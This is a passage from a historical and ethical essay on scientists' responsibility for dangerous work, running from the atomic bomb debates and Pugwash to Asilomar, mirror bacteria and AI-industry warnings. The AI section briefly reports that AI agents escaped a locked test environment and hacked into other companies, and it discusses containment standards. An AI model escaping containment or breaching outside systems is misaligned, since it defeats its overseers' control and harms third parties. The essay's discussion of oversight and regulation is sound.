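The government had also asked four leading project scientists, Compton, Fermi, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, for advice. They replied on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They recognised "our obligation to our nation" to use the bombs to save American lives. They could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But they wrote that scientists had no proprietary rights over atomic energy and no special competence in the political, social and military problems it raised.

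The last two statements are hard to reconcile. Whether direct military use was acceptable was a political and military question, and the scientists on the panel had just answered it. In their defence, the government had asked for their opinion, they were frank about its limits, and they reported fairly that their colleagues disagreed. Whether a demonstration would impress the Japanese was also partly a technical question, although they did not explain their doubts. They advised the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, but President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. According to OSTI's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June.

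Franck's committee and Compton's panel both admitted that knowing physics did not make them experts in politics. Franck's committee thought its knowledge obliged it to speak anyway, on behalf of other nations as well as its own, while Compton's panel put the obligation to American soldiers first.

Szilard had signed the Franck Report, but he wanted to make a different argument. On 3 July Szilard (1945), in *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all "in the present phase of the war", and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed. In a covering letter to colleagues at the project's other sites, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he said that the petition rested on purely moral considerations and admitted that it might have little chance of changing anything. He pointed out that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting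 against Nazi crimes, and rejected the excuse that protest would have been useless. Those Germans would have risked their lives, whereas the scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure. Since the public did not know about the bomb, nobody else could object on its behalf.

Edward Teller, at Los Alamos, declined to sign. He wrote back that he had no hope of clearing his conscience and that the accident of having worked out this dreadful thing should not give scientists a say in how it was used.

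Szilard softened the text to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first atomic bomb test, in New Mexico, and carries 70 names, including his own. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the detailed terms he would impose on Japan and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. It says the danger that justified the work, a German atomic attack, "is averted". According to the editorial notes to *Szilard Petition* (1945), neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. Army files contain lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the dates on which they left the project, so the Army's displeasure may have been real.

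The petition cannot show what most of the Chicago scientists thought, because those who disagreed did not sign it. A secret poll of 150 of them that same month is a better guide. Daniels (1945) reported the result to Compton in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*. About two-thirds of the academic staff he polled voted.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
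| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Either side could claim this result. The first three options, which eventually allow full military use, got 87% of the votes, and the last four, which put another step before full use or rule it out, got 85%. The most popular option is also the vaguest, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing a naval base or a city, and an official could have described Hiroshima in those words. The poll does count against the idea that most Chicago scientists had no scruples. But their laboratory had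 finished most of its share of the work by 1945, so they had more time to think than the people at Los Alamos, who were hurrying to get a bomb ready.

### What Germany's defeat changed

By May 1945 the fear of a German bomb was gone, so the argument from deterrence no longer applied. Nobody seriously thought Japan was about to build one. Franck and his colleagues knew people would find it strange for the scientists who had started the project to object to using the bomb. They answered that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building it so fast.

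The hope of saving American soldiers replaced that fear. It is a serious reason, and the panel relied on it, but it supports a different use of the bomb. Deterrence is a reason to have a bomb and avoid using it, whereas a bomb can end a war quickly only if somebody uses it or threatens to. Scientists who had agreed to build a bomb for deterrence had not thereby agreed to end the war with one. Some of them, such as Szilard, noticed that they were being asked to approve something new.

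Other motives had never depended on Germany. The scientists were as curious in June 1945 as in 1943, and probably more so with the test a few weeks away. Junior physicists who had feared for their careers in 1944 still had reason to. Those who thought officials should make the decisions had no reason to change their minds after Germany's defeat. Groves was still interested in the Soviet Union, and that summer nearly everyone who thought about the post-war world had to think about it too. Few people stopped, perhaps because anyone with several reasons to carry on could easily overlook the loss of one.

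### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

At a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Teller raised the worry that a test might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere, a danger that had nothing to do with how anyone used the bomb.

Air is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so normally they never touch. But in an extremely hot gas, some move fast enough to collide and fuse into other elements, which releases energy. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would heat the surrounding air until that fused too, and it could spread around the world.

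Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to cross half the country by train to discuss it with Compton, who was at his holiday home on a Michigan lake. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) report in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the two men agreed they needed further experiments. In the meantime, Bethe did the calculation. In a 1991 interview, which Horgan (2015) transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and that Teller and Oppenheimer were soon convinced. Teller later had another physicist, Emil Konopinski, work through the problem in more detail.

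Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the fullest version in a secret report, LA-602, dated August 1946. This was a year after the first test, so it records the reasoning better than it records what anyone had in hand at the time. Hot air contains fast electrons, which give off X-rays as they are deflected by nuclei, and because air is transparent to these X-rays, their energy escapes. The three men compared this loss with the gain from fusion by means of a "safety factor":

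safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

A fire can feed itself only if the factor is below 1. To be cautious, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that all the energy released would stay where it was. Even so, the lowest value of the factor was about 1.6, at around 100 billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a bomb heats the air to a few million degrees. A fission bomb would have had to burn more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear material with perfect efficiency to heat a large enough ball of air to the dangerous temperature. The bomb in the first test contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

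The abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that a self-propagating reaction is unlikely to start at any temperature. The three physicists were a little less confident on the last page. They allowed a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and added that even a fire confined to a few hundred metres might cause catastrophic shock and radioactive contamination worldwide. Because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they thought further work was "highly desirable".

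LA-602 was right about the missing experiments. Before the first test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, measured this with a purpose-built accelerator and found that fusion was rarer than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted to know.

Bethe's public statements grew firmer over the years. Soon after the war, as Time reported, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and Bethe (1946) called public concern about it "very well taken". Later he said that it was impossible, not a matter of probability. Ignition was impossible, but in July 1945 that conclusion still rested on calculation. The calculation had a huge margin for error, so the scientists were hardly reckless to rely on it.

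According to a popular story, Compton would go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million, but the figure is doubtful. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. Philip Ball notes in Nautilus that many of Compton's remarks in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which makes one wonder how much of the interview took place. Horgan gives the number as one in three million. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any such chance.

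Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". If he meant it, he thought that even the fear of Hitler, the strongest reason anyone had for building the bomb, could justify only so much risk. He and Oppenheimer saw that they needed to decide how much before they tested anything.

### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

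Oppenheimer had signed the panel's recommendation of direct military use on behalf of its members. In October 1945 he met Truman and said he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman was annoyed because he considered the decision his own, and later called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist". Some of Oppenheimer's colleagues resented being included in his later remark that physicists had "known sin". Lawrence answered that physics had not caused him to know sin, and the mathematician John von Neumann joked that people sometimes confess to a sin to take credit for it.

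It is hard to say exactly what Oppenheimer was confessing to. He never said building the bomb had been a mistake, and he told reporters in Japan in 1960 that he did not regret his part in its technical success, though he did feel bad about it. Perhaps he thought the bomb was justified but still terrible, much as a surgeon may be haunted by a patient's death in an operation that was worth attempting. He was clearer about the future. In *Atomic Explosives*, Oppenheimer (1946) wrote that the only future for these weapons he could regard with any enthusiasm was one in which nobody ever used them in war.

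In 1949 he had a chance to act on that view. Since 1942 Teller had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to start fusion in a heavy form of hydrogen and can be hundreds of times more powerful. After the Soviet test in August 1949, Teller and others pressed for an all-out effort. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked for the opinion of its scientific advisers, whose chairman was Oppenheimer.

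The eight advisers who attended all opposed an all-out effort. They doubted the existing design would work and thought the country could make better use of its materials in ordinary atomic bombs. They also objected on moral grounds, which the 1945 panel had not done. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that such a bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never produce one. Its power had no natural limit, so it would be suited mainly to killing the people of large cities. Fermi and Rabi called it an evil thing in any light, but they proposed asking other countries to join in a promise not to build it. Oppenheimer and Fermi, two of the four men on the 1945 panel that had endorsed using the first bomb, now opposed a larger one.

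Truman overruled them in January 1950, announcing that work on the hydrogen bomb would go on. That summer Fermi did calculations for it at Los Alamos. Bethe had turned down Teller's invitation in 1949, and soon after Truman's announcement he joined eleven other physicists in calling on the United States to promise never to use the bomb first. After the Korean War began in June 1950, he changed his mind and helped too. He hoped at first that the work would prove a hydrogen bomb impossible, but in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked practical. The first full-scale test destroyed a Pacific island in November 1952.

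Fermi and Bethe were not simply inconsistent in advising against the bomb and then helping to build it. A scientist who loses such an argument can join the work out of respect for an elected president's decision, or because the decision has changed what is at stake. Once the United States had committed itself, and the Soviet Union was presumably working on the same bomb, refusing would no longer prevent a race. But scientists had reasoned the same way about Germany in 1939, and this reasoning could justify work on almost any weapon that a rival might also want.

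Oppenheimer stopped resisting the hydrogen bomb for another reason. In 1954, at a hearing that ended with the loss of his security clearance, he said the new design was so "technically sweet" that one could not argue about it. He thought scientists who see something like that go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. Rotblat had heard much the same from colleagues at Los Alamos ten years earlier. Asked when his moral objections to the hydrogen bomb had formed, Oppenheimer said it was when he realised that the United States would use any weapon it had. Bethe, who testified on his behalf, said he had still not resolved his own inner troubles about helping to build the hydrogen bomb.

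## Is it enough to warn the world?

After Hiroshima, physicists could discuss the atomic bomb in public. Some scientists have thought that their only duty is to explain a danger. Rotblat still encountered this view in the 1990s, from scientists who believed they had to make their results known but weren't responsible for what the public did with them. He calls this immoral because it evades personal responsibility for the likely consequences of one's work.

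A scientist who explains a danger clearly has taken some responsibility for the consequences. If Teller was right that elected governments should decide about weapons, explaining the danger may even be the most useful thing she can do. Whether it is enough depends on what warnings achieve and on what she does afterward.

### The atomic scientists go to Washington

On 3 October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which would set up a commission to run atomic energy in the United States. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains why many of the bomb's makers objected. The bill would let the president, in some circumstances, give the two most powerful posts to military officers, and researchers who shared atomic information would risk a fine of up to $100,000 or five years in prison. The House committee held a single day of hearings and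 heard from General Groves and scientists close to the War Department.

Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos protested against the bill. TIME's *The Atomic Age* described them as behaving like "the world's guilty men" and reported that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Szilard and others lobbied Congress in Washington and won a second day of hearings. In November they founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists, with a small office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large trade union federation sided with them. Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and a Senate committee spent most of two months learning nuclear physics before Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, and five civilian commissioners took over from the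 Army the following January.

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer had found the first bill acceptable. Its opponents won, but they had to compromise. The Senate gave the military a liaison committee, and the final law let the president order the commission to hand weapons over to the armed forces.

Even so, a few hundred political beginners had changed a major law in under a year. It helped that they wanted something Congress could grant by itself. They had also hoped for international control of atomic energy, which needed the Soviet Union's agreement, and they never got it. The new civilian commission went on making atomic bombs, and within a few years it was developing the hydrogen bomb.

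### Wiener keeps a paper to himself

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose theories of communication and control had been useful in the war, doubted that sharing information was always harmless. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles, he refused. The *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947).

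Wiener thought Hiroshima had shown that supplying scientific information can have the gravest consequences. He believed that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. If he was right, a duty to inform the public cannot be a duty to publish everything, because an engineer who reads a paper on missile control learns how to control a missile, whatever the paper's author hoped. Wiener told his colleagues about the danger and kept the technical details to himself.

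Wiener admitted that refusing to send the company his paper was only a "pro forma" protest, because the company could get it from the government. He had more control over his future work, and did not expect to publish any that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, an article for an American Trotskyist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and thought that critics with lower moral standards had argued more consistently. Fenwick was right about that one paper, but the refusal made people read an argument they might have ignored in an ordinary essay. Wiener's claim that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians, and could not protect anyone at home, was his weakest, because missiles can also shoot down bombers.

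### An appeal to human beings

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific released far more energy than expected and covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive dust. They fell ill, and one of them died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how the accident broke the secrecy around hydrogen bombs and made fallout a worldwide concern. That December the philosopher Bertrand Russell spoke about the danger on BBC radio. The huge response led him to plan a declaration by a few eminent scientists from different countries and political camps, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*.

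Russell worked closely on the draft with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had refused to keep fission results secret in 1939 and now led a Communist-backed federation of scientists. Einstein signed it on his deathbed. The other signers were Max Born, Percy Bridgman, Leopold Infeld, Hermann Muller, Linus Pauling, Cecil Powell, Joseph Rotblat and Hideki Yukawa. Some scientists Russell approached declined. Bridgman objected to other people forcing social responsibility on scientists, but he accepted it voluntarily by signing.

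Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which Russell presented in London on 9 July 1955, warns that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It asks scientists to meet and discuss the danger, and proposes a resolution urging governments to admit publicly that a world war cannot serve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully. The signers do not think a ban on hydrogen bombs would be enough, because both sides would start making them again as soon as war broke out, but they would welcome one as a first step because it would reduce the fear of a surprise attack. Muller agreed on condition that any disarmament was balanced.

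The signers spoke "as human beings, members of the species Man", and not as members of a nation or creed. This was partly tactical, because Russell wanted a text that people in both Moscow and Washington could accept, so it had to avoid any word that favoured one side. It also follows from the argument, since if nobody can win a nuclear war, advice on how one's own country could win it is useless, and everyone has the same interest in preventing it. The signers' knowledge of physics let them explain what the bombs would do, but it gave them no special authority on whether humanity should renounce war, so they could make that appeal only as people who would die with everyone else.

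They did not ask anyone to stop designing bombs, but others went further. In 1950 the Science Council of Japan vowed never to do research for war, as Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025) recall in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*. In the 1990s Hans Bethe, who had worked on both the atomic and the hydrogen bomb, called on scientists in every country to stop developing and making nuclear weapons. He thought individuals could still influence events by withholding their skills.

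### Did Pugwash work?

The conference that the manifesto proposed took two years to arrange. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting. Seven came from the United States and three from the Soviet Union. The scientists split into three working groups, on radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the social responsibilities of scientists, and chose a committee to organise further meetings. One of these, in London in 1962, had 175 participants.

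The committee decided whom to invite, and people attended as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They talked in private and then published a statement of their findings. Soviet and American participants could therefore discuss ideas without committing their governments to them or appearing to negotiate. Rotblat, who ran the organisation for many years, said in 1967 that it let people air ideas before governments took them up officially. The organisers also wanted to educate the public, but private meetings are not well suited to that.

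People close to Pugwash have made large claims for its influence. Rotblat credits it with work towards the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and towards later treaties on missile defences and medium-range missiles. McMaster University also gives it a crucial role in the test ban. In a 1972 report quoted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, Mikhail Millionshchikov, listed the test ban among the treaties that had come out of Pugwash proposals. However, *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) points out that he wrote the report to justify continued support from his government.

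Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who has worked in the Soviet archives, makes a more independent case that such movements influenced both superpowers. *Unarmed Forces*, Physics Today's review of his book, calls his argument powerful. But the go-betweens also included non-scientists. Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023) gives the central part to Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who travelled between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in the months before the treaty. Cousins also helped write the speech that won Khrushchev over. Both accounts could be partly true, but the treaty is weak evidence for what scientists can achieve without help from people like Cousins.

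The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is a better example, because historians can trace how an idea spread. American scientists feared that if one side built a missile shield, the other would build more missiles to get through it, and that in a crisis each side would be more tempted to strike first. Their Soviet colleagues disagreed at first, and the Americans worked hard at Pugwash to persuade them. The Soviet government later agreed to the limits, but it could have heard the same argument from American officials, and by then it may have doubted that a shield would work. Kraft and colleagues add that many of the relevant documents are still secret. They conclude that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced policy directly.

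Critics in the United States called Pugwash a Communist front, and Soviet hawks said that it served Western imperialism. The organisers broke with Eaton after two years because Americans had come to see him as pro-Soviet. The more serious complaint is that participants were not really independent. The Chinese government controlled its delegation, some American participants kept in close touch with the White House, and the State Department at times restricted whom they could meet.

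These ties made Pugwash less neutral, but they also allowed it to be useful. A Soviet academician whom nobody in the Kremlin listened to would have been freer to speak, but persuading him would have achieved little. Still, access may have narrowed the discussion. In the 1960s the American and Soviet participants took nuclear deterrence as their starting point, while the Japanese wanted to abolish the weapons, a position closer to the manifesto's.

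### Warnings about AI

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but it did not call for any specific action. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reproduces a far more specific statement from October 2025, in which more than 50,000 people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

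In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. A week later 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they were asking only for the ability to brake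 if necessary, not for a pause.

The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed by that evening, and nearly 10% at Anthropic. The letter begins by saying that a better future is "not guaranteed". Mowshowitz quotes an objection from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race to superintelligence. Soares says that experts are arguing over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that a bridge whose engineers disagreed in this way would be closed at once. Mowshowitz replies that many of the signers would not have signed a blunter letter. He is probably right, and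 a government may well pay more attention to a mild letter from several chief scientists than to a frightening one from outsiders. But readers of the mild letter could easily miss how bad some of its signers think things might get, which is the main thing a warning should tell them.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI and does not work for a frontier AI company, was blunter. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he said that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. He wanted governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicines and aviation, and to make developers prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to release. Like the signers of 1955, he appealed to what people on every side have in common, speaking as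 a father and grandfather.

In October more than 400 scientists, including Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems during tests (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Companies would have to report every escape to this body, and the reports would eventually become public. The proposal is less ambitious than controlling the pace of AI, but it would be much easier to tell whether a company had complied.

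Lawmakers may also respond to a warning by asking the industry it came from to act. The employees had asked the government to act because companies could not slow down alone. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws then called on the companies to immediately agree on a framework for pacing themselves. If each side waits for the other, the warning will not have changed anything.

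### Warning while building

Many of the people who signed these statements went on building more powerful AI. This doesn't make their warnings less likely to be true, just as a doctor who smokes can be right about cigarettes. Some people suspect that talk of catastrophe is advertising, since it makes the product sound impressive. Bengio told the Security Council that he understood the distrust, but that independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour.

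Warning people can satisfy a duty that comes from knowing about a danger, but those who build a dangerous technology must also try to contain the danger they are creating. A passer-by who sees a dangerous dog loose in the street may have done enough once he has shouted, but the dog's breeder must do more than put up a sign and leave the gate open. The sign makes the breeder's position worse in one respect, because it proves that he knew about the danger. Likewise, people who have signed a statement about extinction cannot later say that the possibility never occurred to them.

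The signers have a good reply, that they would stop if everyone did. Suppose a fisherman believes that his fleet is destroying the fish stocks. If he alone stays ashore, the other boats will catch his share, so he is not a hypocrite if he keeps fishing while campaigning for a quota that would bind him too. An Anthropic employee makes the same point in a comment on the letter "Pacing the Frontier": "We can't do this unless everyone does" (copied from the letter's website by the GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026). John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps to make it common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. A company has less reason to fear proposing limits if it can see that its rivals would accept them. Insiders may also get a better hearing than people who have left, as the well-connected scientists at Pugwash did.

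This comparison makes the AI companies look somewhat better than they should, because overfishing does not kill the people on shore. The reply also assumes that one company stopping by itself would achieve nothing. Bengio rejects the companies' claim that they would slow down if they could. "They can," he said, although he added that nobody should count on it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July escape had forced the company to pause its training. A company can therefore stop for a while without waiting for its rivals, though this does not prove that it could sustain a long pause.

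The fisherman's sincerity is also easier to test, because he has named a rule that would cost him money and people can see whether he keeps it. Someone who asks the government to develop tools for a possible slowdown has not yet promised to slow down. Asking may be all an ordinary employee can do. One Google engineer signed by name and wrote of worrying that the company was making catastrophe more likely, which took some courage for someone who cannot change Google's plans. Amodei has much more say over what Anthropic trains. His signature would count for more if he also said exactly which limits Anthropic would accept and what would make it stop even if its rivals did not.

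## When have researchers halted their own work?

Scientists show more convincingly that they believe their own warnings when they stop their experiments than when they only sign a statement, because stopping requires a sacrifice. In 1974, molecular biologists in many countries put off experiments that some of them badly wanted to do, although none had yet hurt anyone. People who hope for similar restraint in AI often cite this example.

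### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Certain enzymes cut DNA at particular points, and others join the cut ends. If a biologist puts the joined DNA into a bacterium in the right form, the bacterium copies it whenever it divides, so one altered cell can become billions overnight. Biologists can then study a gene far more easily, or use the bacteria to make human proteins such as insulin.

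Discover magazine credits Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, with making the first hybrid DNA molecule from two different organisms. Berg wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a young researcher there, phoned Berg and urged him not to do it.

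Pollack feared that the altered bacteria might get into a laboratory worker's gut, multiply, and spread from person to person, carrying genes from the tumour virus SV40. Nobody knew whether the virus could cause cancer in people. According to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Pollack later compared the situation to the days before the atomic bomb. Berg consulted other colleagues and found he could not prove the experiment was safe. His group joined the two kinds of DNA in a test tube but never put the result into bacteria.

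### The moratorium of 1974

Berg could settle the matter alone only while few others knew how to do such experiments. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had found a much easier method. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how they put a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into a small ring of DNA and inserted the ring into *E. coli*, which copied it and became resistant. When Boyer described the work at a conference that June, some of the audience realised that many laboratories would soon be able to combine almost any genes. They wrote to Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, asking him to investigate the dangers, and a narrow majority voted to publish the letter.

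Handler turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. In an open letter published that July, the group asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The group asked for caution, but not a halt, in experiments with animal DNA in general. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early the next year.

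Cohen and Boyer also signed the letter. No law backed the moratorium, but it held for about seven months, and historians know of no clear breach. Leo Szilard's attempt to keep fission results quiet in 1939 had collapsed as soon as one laboratory refused. The biologists' moratorium was easier to keep because a laboratory that did a forbidden experiment would gain little unless it published the result, which would reveal the breach to everyone, including its funders. In 1939, Szilard was trying to prevent publication itself. The biologists also knew roughly when they could argue for resuming the work.

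### Matching the precautions to the risk

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They came to review the research and discuss how to deal with its "potential biohazards", according to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Several participants wanted no rules. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now thought the moratorium should end, and Joshua Lederberg worried that any guidelines would become law.

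Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, made agreement easier by proposing that scientists could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, in addition to containing them in a safe room. Lawyers at the meeting also warned the scientists that an injured laboratory worker could sue them, which seems to have focused their attention. On the last day, nearly everyone voted to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous.

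| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Genes from cold-blooded animals | Limited access, and enclosed cabinets for work that might throw droplets into the air |
| Moderate | Genes from mammals and birds, or from animal viruses | Gloves, and air pressure kept low so that air flows into the room; weakened bacteria |
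| High | Organisms that might cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, changes of clothing, treatment of all air and waste |
| Too dangerous for now | DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, or toxin genes | Put off |

These ratings were educated guesses, because nobody had measured the danger of a bacterium with a mouse gene in it. The scientists asked for more care with mammalian DNA than with frog DNA because they reasoned that it was more likely to contain a hidden virus that could infect people.

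In June 1976 the NIH turned the agreement into detailed guidelines, in some respects stricter than the scientists had proposed, and made them a condition of its grants. Meanwhile, researchers tested the assumptions behind the guidelines and found that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. To test the original fear, government scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The virus's genes were far less infectious inside the bacteria than the virus was by itself. The NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions.

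The danger turned out to be much smaller than people had feared, and some biologists, Watson among them, came to regard the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments and the rules that followed as an overreaction. But nobody had shown in 1974 that the danger was small, and seven months was a short delay to accept in order to find out more. It also helped to start with strict rules, which biologists could easily relax if they proved unnecessary, because nobody could have called back a tumour-causing bacterium once it had spread.

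### Who was missing from Asilomar?

The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. Berg later defended this choice on the grounds that they had only a few days and that laboratory safety was urgent and something they knew how to discuss. A treaty banning biological weapons was also about to come into force. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, went on to use genetic engineering in a large secret weapons programme. The scientists at Asilomar could hardly have stopped that programme, but they could have made governments think earlier about how someone might misuse the new methods.

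Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. They were making public policy, he said, "and they were making it in private". The charge of privacy was a little unfair, because the organisers had invited journalists and had asked a government agency to write the rules. His complaint about who had decided was more justified, since nearly all the voters were biologists who wanted to get back to work and people living near their laboratories had no vote.

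When Harvard University planned a high-containment laboratory in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called its own temporary halt and appointed a board of residents without expertise in the field. After questioning scientists for months, the board let the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. Its decision undermines the argument that scientists had to regulate themselves because outsiders would panic or fail to understand.

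In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers answered the old criticisms by putting weapons and dangerous pathogens on the programme and by inviting ethicists, social scientists and others from outside the laboratory. This was a real improvement because it gave more people a chance to object, but the organisers still chose the guests and did not let the public decide.

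### Mirror life

Biologists at the anniversary meeting also discussed mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of all these molecules.

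In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might grow inside people, animals and plants almost unopposed. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It might spread around the world if it found enough nutrients that are identical to their mirror images, or if someone engineered it to live on ordinary sugars. The group published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article and called for a halt to work on creating mirror life unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe.

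Some of the scientists who gave the warning had hoped to build mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up. Like Pollack's phone call, the warning came before anyone had taken the dangerous step, but much earlier. The group thought that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would take a great deal of money and skill. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can make these without a living mirror cell, so giving up the cell would do little harm to medicine.

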